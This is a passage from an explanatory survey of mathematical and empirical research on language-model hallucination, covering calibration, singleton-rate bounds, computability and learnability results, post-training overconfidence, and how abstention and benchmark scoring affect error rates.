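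Pretraining tends to make δ small because a large δ leaves an easy way to improve the model's predictions. The usual training loss is the average of −log q(x) over texts from the training distribution. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every text in T by s, then rescale all probabilities so that they add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

−p(T) log s + log(s·q(T) + 1 − q(T)).

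At s = 1, the slope of this expression is q(T) − p(T), so its size is δ. In the example, the slope is 0.10, so reducing s lowers the loss. The loss is lowest when s is about 0.64, which brings q(T) down from 70% to 60%. A model that could easily make this adjustment should therefore have learned it during training. The argument also requires the training loss to reflect the loss on new text, which it may not do if the model has memorized its training documents.

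### From generating to classifying

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid text with the task of recognizing it. They imagine an exam in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can take this exam by accepting the texts in T and rejecting the rest. They prove that

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

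The factor of two comes from considering the two possible mistakes separately:

- **The model accepts an erroneous text.** Each erroneous text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam. But the model generates every text it accepts with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- **The model rejects valid texts.** Suppose these make up 20% of the training distribution, and so 10% of the exam. If δ = 0, the model also gives a total probability of 20% to the texts it rejects. At most |V| of those texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the 20%. The rest goes to errors.

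A model therefore generates many errors whenever its probabilities poorly separate valid texts from invalid ones, unless δ or |V|/|E| is large. The bound on spelling mistakes is low because spelling follows patterns that a good model can learn. No model can recognize a person's correct birthday without having seen it, since birthdays follow no pattern.

Some models also fail on patterns that others can learn. A trigram model must complete "She was completely out of…" and "He was completely out of…" the same way, because it uses only the last two words. If the two prompts are equally common and the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues derive this from a version of the theorem for questions with exactly one valid answer. That version has no δ, so a trigram model can't avoid these errors by giving up calibration.

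### The singleton bound for birthdays

To apply the theorem to arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers. The training examples may contain abstentions, which count as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the fraction of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with a definite answer.

If a question never appears with an answer in the training data, the trained model cannot depend on the correct answer. We can therefore imagine that nature chooses the answer after training has finished. Whichever answers the model accepts, its expected misclassification rate on such a question is then one half. Doubling it gives the full probability of the unseen facts, and the Good–Turing argument estimates that probability from the singleton rate. With at least 99% probability, the result is

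error rate ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

A birthday question has 364 possible wrong answers, ignoring leap years. Suppose the singleton rate is 20%. With a million training examples, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%, and the third is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or about 11.8%. That leaves a lower bound of about 7.7% minus δ. With a billion examples, the third term falls to about 0.5%, and the bound rises to about 19% minus δ.

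Kalai and colleagues also describe a model with δ = 0 that comes close to this minimum. It memorizes every answer in the training data. For an unseen question, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer uniformly at random. With at least 99% probability, its error rate is at most

sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N,

where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. The two bounds approach each other as the data grow:

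| Training examples N | Lower bound when δ = 0 | Upper bound for the memorizing model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | None | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 million | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. If a million examples consist of 200,000 birthdays mentioned once each and 800,000 mentions of 5,000 celebrities' birthdays, the singleton rate is 20%, although nearly 98% of the people appear only once. The error rate is likewise calculated for users who ask about each person as often as that person appears in the training data. Someone who asks mostly about obscure people will get wrong answers more often.

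### Capitals, references and arithmetic

Country capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is about zero and the theorem gives no positive lower bound on the error rate. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. The theorem doesn't cover arithmetic, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers even if it has never read that 17 is less than 252,395.

Invented books and articles are harder to explain. Authors, publishers and databases all advertise publications, so most references should appear several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for models to invent them, except perhaps for very recent works that few pages mention yet. Models have nevertheless often invented references. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but it means the singleton rate can't be the reason.

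Both papers suggest that errors about references may come from limitations of the model. A neural network has to store references alongside everything else it learns, and it does so less reliably than a database. If this is right, developers could reduce these errors by letting the model look up references, even in a database built only from its training data. That database would not help with a birthday that never appears in the training data.

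### How a model can escape the bound

The bound subtracts δ, so a model with a large enough δ may have no errors at all. But it may also have just as many as before. Suppose one-fifth of birthday questions concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and the training distribution always gives a date. Four possible models then compare as follows:

| Known birthdays | Unseen birthdays | δ | Error rate |
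|---|---|---|---|
| Random date | Random date | 0 | 99.7% |
| Correct date | Random date | 0 | 19.9% |
| Correct date | The same guess every time for each person | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Correct date | "I don't know" | 20% | 0 |

The last two models have almost the same δ, but only one avoids false answers. Miscalibration makes a low error rate possible but does not guarantee it.

Kalai and Vempala say their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues expect post-training to reduce hallucination and increase δ, as the last model in the table illustrates. The model's confidence can still be well calibrated.

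Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that facts are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, any model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. To prevent this, the model has to stop making statements outside its training data, because more training data alone isn't enough.

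That would also prevent it from discovering anything. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original assumptions leave almost no probability for statements that are both unseen and true. Science doesn't fit these assumptions, because existing knowledge makes some new hypotheses much more plausible than others. Language models have already contributed to new results, such as a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra.

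They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. If α is 10% and β is 50%, a model that generates statements from the frontier will produce, on average, between one and nine falsehoods for each discovery. Facts seen once then indicate both how much remains to be discovered and how much a model may get wrong.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once consistently led to more discoveries, though the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

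### Tests with controlled training data

The bound is hard to check on ordinary training data because nobody knows the true distribution of facts. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built datasets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. A monofact, a term they take from Kalai and Vempala, is a fact that appears exactly once.

The simplest models tested were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, then generated 10,000 records of its own. As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This fits the bound because the models' miscalibration also rose with the share of monofacts.

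Miao and Kearns deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some training examples. In some bigram experiments, repeating about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate. They suggest that repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well, so it generates fewer uncertain statements.

Researchers trained four small language models on invented biographies, each with a name, a birth date, a hometown and four other details. In one experiment with T5-Small, 27.65% of the training examples were monofacts, meaning facts that appeared only once in the training data. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%, while the error rate on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, the model kept getting slightly better at direct questions but continued to hallucinate more.

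Repeating examples late reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models. Repeating them early reduced hallucination by 8–10% in the GPT-2 models and had no lasting effect in the T5 models. Repeating them at both stages did not reduce hallucination in any of the models.

These experiments support the link between monofacts and hallucination, but they don't show that miscalibration reliably reduces hallucination. As in the birthday table, the effect depends on where the model moves its probability. The models were also small and the facts artificial. Repeating examples may also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often or become worse at learning general rules.

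### Are pretrained models calibrated over meanings?

The theorems apply to real models only if pretraining makes those models roughly calibrated. Calibration is hard to measure for free text because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked each model the same question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning. They treated the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

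This is a form of confidence calibration, but the confidence comes from how often the model generates a given answer. It therefore tests something close to generative calibration without measuring δ itself. A user who sees only one answer can't see this confidence. OpenAI describes an open model that was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, and the disagreement between them shows that it was guessing.

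Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a word or a full sentence. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones.

The explanation resembles the argument for a small δ. If a model's most common answer has 70% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its training loss by making all versions of that answer less likely. To learn this adjustment, it must be able to tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. In an experiment, models that could easily learn to predict their own answers in this way were better calibrated. Some steps of the explanation remain unproved.

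The explanation doesn't cover models that reason in writing before they answer, because they may be unable to predict which answer the reasoning will produce. On mathematics problems, pretrained models that reasoned this way were underconfident. Their most common answer to grade-school problems was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the samples.

### What post-training does to calibration

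Many of the post-trained models in the same experiments were overconfident, though the kind of post-training seems to matter. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on people's preferences between answers. Imitation training, unlike preference training, uses the same loss as pretraining, which rewards calibrated probabilities.

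*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the change on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. It compared the probabilities six open models gave to the four options with how often those options were correct. The table shows the average gap in percentage points for each pretrained model and its post-trained version in the usual chat format.

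| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

Every model became more accurate and less calibrated. On average, post-training added 13.1 points to the calibration gap, and the chat format added another 2.7. The models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when a user suggested it. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore improved calibration without retraining.

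This loss of calibration differs from the one Kalai and colleagues expect in a model that stops hallucinating. The multiple-choice test measured confidence calibration, not generative calibration, and had no option to abstain. An overconfident model is more like the third model in the birthday table, which settles on a guess without becoming more accurate.

Miscalibration from post-training is sometimes easy to repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a model that looked badly miscalibrated after post-training on human preferences. Scaling with a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on several tasks. The model's probabilities had become too extreme, but they still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. More intensive training might cause distortions that this method can't fix, according to the paper.

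Newer reasoning models often learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check rewards correct final answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that every model it tested had a calibration error above 0.3 on mathematical reasoning, mostly from overconfidence, and that this kind of training increased the overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory doesn't predict good calibration on such tasks, but their pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned in writing. Pretrained models' calibration therefore seems to depend on the task and on how researchers measure confidence.

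A reward for correctness alone gives a confident wrong answer the same score as an abstention. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a second reward that depends on the model's other answers to the same question. A correct answer gets a higher reward if the others agree with it in meaning, and a wrong one gets a higher reward if they disagree. This trains the model to be consistent when it is right and to vary its answers when it is wrong, so that repeated sampling reveals its uncertainty.

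## What computability theory proves about hallucination

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that every language model hallucinates, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts. This claim is much broader than the singleton bound, which covers only arbitrary facts. They treat a model as a computable function, meaning a program that takes any question and always finishes with an answer. They treat the truth as another function, with exactly one correct answer to each question. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from the truth on at least one question.

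### The diagonal argument

A diagonal argument can construct a set of correct answers that no model on a list fully matches. The correct answer to the first question is chosen to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second to differ from the second model's, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **Yes** | Yes |
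| Model 3 | No | No | **No** |
| Truth | No | No | Yes |

Each model gets exactly one of the three questions wrong. The construction also works for an infinite list of models. Georg Cantor used it to prove that no list contains every real number, and Dawid's adversary does something similar when it computes a forecast and picks the opposite outcome.

Training changes a model, so Xu and colleagues give each stage of training its own row. Numbering starts at zero, and model i after j examples gets row (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j, which is at least j. If the model learns the questions in list order, the question that the proof guarantees it gets wrong therefore comes after all the ones it has learned.

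To make every model fail infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose a correct answer to the i-th question that differs from the answers of all the first i models. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and on every later one. Their three theorems cover different sets of models:

| Theorem | Models | Truth | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any list that a program can print | One for the whole list | At least one per model |
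| 2 | Any list that a program can print | One for the whole list | Infinitely many per model |
| 3 | Any single computable model | May differ from model to model | Infinitely many |

The first two theorems apply to all models that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. According to Xu and colleagues, this includes all current language models. The list cannot contain every computable model and nothing else, because the truth built from it would itself be a computable function missing from the list. Theorem 3 therefore applies to one model at a time.

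The truth is computable in all three theorems, so some other program answers every question correctly. The theorems rule out a model that would be right whatever the truth turned out to be, but not one that is right about the actual truth.

### Questions with fixed answers

Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination can't be eliminated in the real world, because their formal world is part of the real one. But birthdays and capital cities don't depend on what a model answers, and a finite table of them is computable. To apply to real questions, the argument needs true answers that are hard to compute and that nobody constructed to make a model fail.

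The halting problem asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program answers this correctly in every case. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that any program that always answers the question with yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. If it made only 50 mistakes, a table of 50 corrections would turn it into a perfect program, which Turing ruled out.

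Mohsin and colleagues repeat the diagonal argument and infer from the infinitely many failures that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This doesn't follow, since a program that is wrong on every millionth question also fails infinitely often. Their proof also has a slip. They choose which model to contradict on question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k, so they contradict each model only once. Xu and colleagues' proof avoids this problem.

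Other questions are computable but take too long to answer. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing all strings of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, more than 10¹⁵ when n = 50, so no polynomial-time model can list them all once n is large enough. A sensible model would reply that the list is too long to write out, but their definition counts this reply as a hallucination.

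Under the definition, "I don't know" is also a hallucination whenever the correct answer is something else. Xu and colleagues discuss refusals separately. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that a model that answers even one unseen question will hallucinate in some formal world. This is a weak claim, because even answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is a hallucination in a formal world where France has a different capital.

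They also exempt models that consult outside knowledge, because a database can contain information about the truth that the training examples lack. The exemption makes sense for a database compiled by people who know the answers, but it doesn't cover a calculator or code interpreter, because a model combined with another program is still a computable system.

None of these theorems is about confidence. Suppose a system guesses whether programs halt, reports 60% confidence each time and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is calibrated even though it is wrong infinitely often. A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved.

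### Infinitely many errors with negligible probability

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results offer little insight into probabilities. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) address this limitation in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first strengthen the negative result by constructing a single truth on which every computable model fails infinitely often. That truth can't be computable, because otherwise some computable model would match it.

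A model can make infinitely many errors that users are very unlikely to encounter. Suppose users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the 20th makes infinitely many errors, but the chance that any given query is one of those questions is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired for every truth, including uncomputable ones, and for every source of questions. The method needs enough training examples, drawn independently from the same source as the users' questions, and every example's answer must be acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues call this last condition strong but note that it would essentially be enough if the most common answer to each question were acceptable.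 To know in advance how many examples are enough, developers also need to know roughly how long the questions are.

The method in the proof is rote memorization. It stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns a blank for any other question. The method guarantees a low error rate only if the training data includes nearly all the questions users are likely to ask, word for word. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible 20-character texts made from 26 letters and a space, and the guarantee requires more examples than that.

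No training method can avoid this exponential growth without assumptions about the truth. If the truth could be anything, the answers to new questions can't be predicted from the answers to past ones. Suzuki and colleagues show that for any training method given too few examples, there is some truth and some source of questions for which the average error rate is at least one half.

They conclude that the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument, explains the hallucinations that cause trouble in practice. This seems right, but "enough data" may be unattainable. The singleton bound reflects the same shortage of data. The guarantee is also an average over the usual questions, so it doesn't protect someone who deliberately asks the kinds of questions the model gets wrong.

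Suzuki and colleagues count the memorizer's blanks as errors unless a blank is an acceptable answer. If blanks counted as abstentions, the memorizer would never hallucinate, even if it had seen only one correct example. More data would only increase its coverage, the set of questions it answers definitively.

### What an error-free system must leave unanswered

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how large that coverage can be. A system that always abstains makes no errors but is useless. A more demanding goal is to take a formal theory, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, and answer every question it settles. The theory proves some sentences, refutes others by proving their negations, and leaves the rest undecided.

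Suppose a theory is consistent, a program can list its axioms, and the theory is strong enough for Rosser's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. Then no program that always finishes can answer Yes to every provable sentence and No to every refutable one, even if it may answer Yes, No or Abstain to the undecided ones. If such a program existed, the sentences it answered Yes to would form a set that contains everything provable and nothing refutable. This set would be computable, since anyone could test a sentence by running the program. But no computable set separates the provable sentences from the refutable ones in this way, a fact Imamura takes from the logician Raymond Smullyan's 1958 work.

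A self-referential sentence shows why. Let G be the sentence "this program does not answer Yes to G". The program always finishes, and the theory can prove the result of any finished computation, so it settles G in every case:

| Program's response to G | Theory's verdict on G | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Refutes it | Wrong answer |
| No | Proves it | Wrong answer |
| Abstain | Proves it | No answer to a settled question |

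An error-free program must abstain on G, and G is then true and provable. The proof goes through the program's computation step by step and shows that it didn't end in Yes, which takes more work than the program did. Developers could add the correct answer to G to a table, but there would be a new sentence of the same kind for the improved program.

The theorem doesn't quantify how much coverage an error-free system must give up. Sentences like G may be rare among the questions people ask, and a system could abstain on them and still answer a great many others.

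A program that is allowed to run forever can avoid this limit. It searches through all possible proofs, answering Yes if it finds a proof of the sentence and No if it finds a refutation. It eventually answers every settled question correctly, but it never stops on an undecided one, so a user who has waited a year can't tell whether an answer is still coming. If the user sets a deadline after which the program abstains, the theorem applies again. Imamura also proves that for some harder families of questions, even programs that may run forever cannot be both error-free and complete.

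The obstacle disappears for decidable theories, in which an algorithm can determine whether any given sentence is provable. Examples are Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition but not multiplication of whole numbers, and the theory of real closed fields, which covers both operations on real numbers. Imamura warns that a deployed language model may still answer incorrectly even though such an algorithm exists. The algorithm may also be too slow to use. According to Xu and colleagues, deciding Presburger sentences of length n takes at least about 2^(2^(cn)) steps in the worst case, for some constant c. When cn is 10, this number has 309 digits.

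### Learning what is true from examples

These results are about which programs can match a fixed truth. A related line of research, which began with Mark Gold's 1967 work on identifying a language from its sentences, is about how much a program can learn about the truth from examples. A "language" here is a set of valid statements, and the learner is given a list of possible languages that includes the true one. It receives valid statements one at a time, with each eventually appearing, and guesses the language after each statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is always the true language.

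Whether this is possible depends on the list. Suppose the statements are the positive whole numbers, and the even numbers are valid in every language. The first k odd numbers are also valid in language k, and all odd numbers are valid in the full language. An adversary shows 1 and successive even numbers until the learner guesses language 1. It then adds 3 and continues with even numbers until the learner guesses language 2, then adds 5, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the language the adversary is waiting for is the true one, and the learner fails. Otherwise every number eventually appears, so the full language is the true one, but the learner has guessed a smaller language infinitely often.

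*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies this to programs that detect hallucinations. The detector sees valid statements and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces an invalid statement.

A model that can produce any positive number hallucinates unless every positive number is valid. An adversary repeatedly waits for the detector to report hallucination, then reveals the next odd number as valid. If one of these reports never comes, the detector misses a real hallucination. If the reports always come, every number turns out to be valid, and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

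Karbasi and colleagues prove that, for any list of languages, hallucinations can be detected from valid statements alone exactly when the language can be identified from them. A program that can identify the language can detect hallucinations by checking more and more of the model's output against its current guess. Conversely, a learner can use a detector to identify the language by treating each candidate as if it were a model's output. The examples eventually rule out candidates that leave out a valid statement, and the detector eventually rules out those that contain an invalid one. The learner picks the first candidate on the list that passes both tests.

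If the detector also sees invalid statements labelled as such, it can succeed for every list. It reports hallucination as soon as it finds a labelled invalid statement that the model would produce. Every invalid statement eventually appears with its label, so if the model hallucinates, the detector will find an example. But the time this takes can't be known in advance, and until the detector finds an example, it reports that the model doesn't hallucinate.

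Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training with human feedback, which marks some answers as wrong. The theorem shows that labelled errors add information that correct examples can't supply. But real feedback covers only a tiny share of possible falsehoods, and some of its labels are wrong. Karbasi and colleagues leave the effect of wrong labels as an open question. Their detector also tests the model as a whole, while most users want to know whether a particular answer is true.

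### Avoiding errors by saying less

Generating new valid statements is easier than identifying the language. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable list of infinite languages, a program can eventually produce only new, valid statements. In the example with whole numbers, it can keep producing even numbers it hasn't seen.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, say that a generator has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid statement that isn't in its training data. For example, a program that never produces a new odd number lacks breadth if all odd numbers are valid. They prove that if a learner can't identify the language, no generator in a large class can have breadth and also avoid errors. A generator belongs to this class if a program can decide whether it could ever produce a given text. The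 class includes every system that generates text one token at a time, even one that uses other programs.

The adversary forces the trade-off in the example. If language k is the true one, a generator with breadth and no errors must eventually produce exactly the even numbers and the first k odd ones. The adversary then reveals the next odd number, which the generator had just excluded. If this goes on forever, all numbers are valid, but the generator keeps leaving some out.

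Kalavasis and colleagues also consider a more lenient definition of breadth, which allows a generator to leave out any finite number of valid statements. The impossibility remains if the generator must eventually stop changing the set of statements it can produce. But Kleinberg and Fan Wei later showed that a generator can avoid errors and still cover a substantial part of the language. With labelled errors, a generator can achieve both breadth and freedom from errors for every countable list.

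Das and Srivastava's harsher result about models that innovate doesn't apply here, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator has a list of possible languages, which it can use to establish that some unseen statements are safe. Breadth also differs from generative calibration, because it doesn't depend on how often a generator produces each statement.

### Karpowicz's four properties

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, claims a still more general result. No language model can have four properties at once when it answers a question that requires combining different pieces of knowledge. The properties are truthfulness, conservation of information, revelation of relevant knowledge, and optimality. Together they sound like a description of a model that doesn't hallucinate, but their definitions come from the theory of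 auctions. The bidders are parts of the model, such as its attention heads, which compete to influence the answer:

- **Truthfulness** means that each component does best by reporting its own information accurately. The answer itself may still be false.
- **Conservation** means that the components' "information contributions" add up to zero.
- **Revelation** means that a component with relevant knowledge loses nothing by taking part.
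- **Optimality** means that the answer is as close to the truth as the available knowledge allows.

The first proof uses a theorem about auctions. If bidders report truthfully and the outcome is best for the group, the standard payments can't be negative, and their total is positive whenever some bidder's information changes the outcome for the others. Karpowicz equates these payments with information contributions, so their total isn't zero and conservation fails. The standard auction keeps the other three properties, including optimality. A model could therefore violate conservation and still give the best answer its knowledge allows.

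A useful model should not satisfy conservation. Karpowicz writes that if contributions can't be negative and must add up to zero, "no agent can contribute" without violating conservation. A model that correctly combines two true facts violates it just as much as one that invents a third.

The second proof concerns components that state probabilities, which the model averages. Each component's contribution is its weighted score under a proper scoring rule, and the model subtracts the score of the averaged forecast. Suppose two equally weighted components give a claim probabilities of 40% and 80%, so the averaged forecast is 60%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

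| | 40% forecast | 80% forecast | Mean of the two scores | Score of the 60% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| The claim is false | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The contributions would add up to zero only if the last two columns were equal. They differ by 0.04 in both rows because averaging the forecasts improved the score, so the model violates conservation. Karpowicz interprets the gap as a sign of overconfidence, but the averaged forecast of 60% is less confident than the 80% forecast that went into it. A third proof shows a similar gap in how transformers, the networks behind most language models, combine their attention heads.

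None of this sets a minimum rate of false answers. In one of Karpowicz's examples, a model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but not about how the talks ended. One answer in the example states exactly that. Karpowicz grants that this answer is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that users may find it irritating and unsatisfying.

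## Abstention and the claim that hallucination cannot be solved

The dispute over these theorems became public in September 2025, when OpenAI released a preprint of Kalai and colleagues' paper. Ha (2025) wrote in the TechCrunch article *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?* that hallucination would never be completely eliminated. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield went further in an essay republished by ScienceAlert, writing that the preprint had shown hallucinations to be "mathematically inevitable" and that the problem might be unfixable for consumers. But OpenAI's announcement calls this inevitability a misconception, because models can abstain when uncertain.

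The theorems in the preprint support OpenAI on this point, since a model can avoid the singleton bound by abstaining. The factor of two in the main theorem comes from comparing generated text with an exam in which half the texts are errors. Xing mistakenly attributes it to mistakes that accumulate from word to word, which would affect any model that writes long answers.

OpenAI's reply is true, but a model can avoid hallucinating by answering every question with "I don't know." The reply leaves open how many errors a model can avoid by abstaining and how many correct answers its users lose.

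### When to answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and an abstention earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − L(1 − p).

The expected score for answering is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If we call this threshold t, then L = t/(1 − t). The model should answer when its confidence is above t and abstain when it is below. At exactly t, both choices have the same expected score.

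| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

Kalai and colleagues credit the approach to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern-recognition systems that may reject doubtful cases.

If a model's confidence is calibrated and it answers only when that confidence is at least t, then on average at least a fraction t of its answers are right. To see why, let n(p) be the number of questions on which the model has confidence p. On average, p·n(p) of its answers to these questions are right. Over all p ≥ t, the model gives Σ n(p) answers and on average gets Σ p·n(p) of them right, which is at least t·Σ n(p) because every p in the sum is at least t.

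If calibration is imperfect, accuracy on the answered questions can fall below t by at most the total calibration error on those questions divided by their number. A small average error across all questions can therefore allow a large shortfall when the model answers few of them. For example, a total calibration error of 20 over 1,000 questions averages 0.02 per question. But if the model answers only 100 of them and all the error comes from overconfidence on those, its accuracy could be 20 percentage points below t.

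Suppose a calibrated model faces 1,000 questions and is 95% confident on 600, 70% confident on 200 and 30% confident on the other 200. If it answers everything, the expected number of errors is 30 + 60 + 140 = 230. The table compares this with abstaining below each of two confidence thresholds, and gives the scores under three penalties.

| Rule | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 9 |
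|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 1,000 | 770 | 230 | 770 | 540 | −1,300 |
| Answer at 50% or more | 800 | 710 | 90 | 710 | 620 | −100 |
| Answer at 90% or more | 600 | 570 | 30 | 570 | 540 | 300 |

A different rule scores best under each penalty. Moving from the first rule to the third avoids 200 errors but withholds 200 correct answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, and an error about a drug dose does much more harm than one in a pub quiz.

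Thirty errors remain even at the 90% threshold. The expected number of errors is Σ (1 − p)·n(p) over the answered questions, which is zero only if the model is certain of every answer or gives none. In this example, the model is never certain, so it would have to abstain on all 1,000 questions to avoid errors. If it answered the 600 questions at 95% and its errors were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be about 4 in 100 trillion.

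A model can be certain of some answers, for instance when it has checked a calculation with reliable software. But Imamura proved that a program that always finishes and never errs must abstain even on some questions that arithmetic settles. Hallucination is avoidable in the sense that no theorem forces a model to answer, but a model that has to answer questions on which it is less than certain will eventually hallucinate.

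### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. L and t are then both zero, so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A blind guess at a birthday, for example, has an expected score of 1/365. Kalai and colleagues prove that some answer scores better on average than abstaining whatever the model believes, provided that the list of possible answers is finite and at least one is correct. The answers' chances of being correct then add up to at least one, so some answer has a chance above zero.

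Kalai and colleagues observed the effect in two OpenAI models they tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions first without mentioning scoring, then with an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
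| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first two rows, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its earlier abstentions were also well chosen. Telling it to guess added answers to about 62% of the questions but raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points, so roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong.

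Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" may score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6. They argue that adding separate tests for hallucination won't help much, because developers choose models by their scores on the main benchmarks. The proof shows which behaviour earns the best score, but not how strongly scores influence developers.

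### Stating the penalty in the question

They propose an "open rubric", which means telling the model how each question will be scored. The model can then guess in an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers and abstain where the penalty is high.

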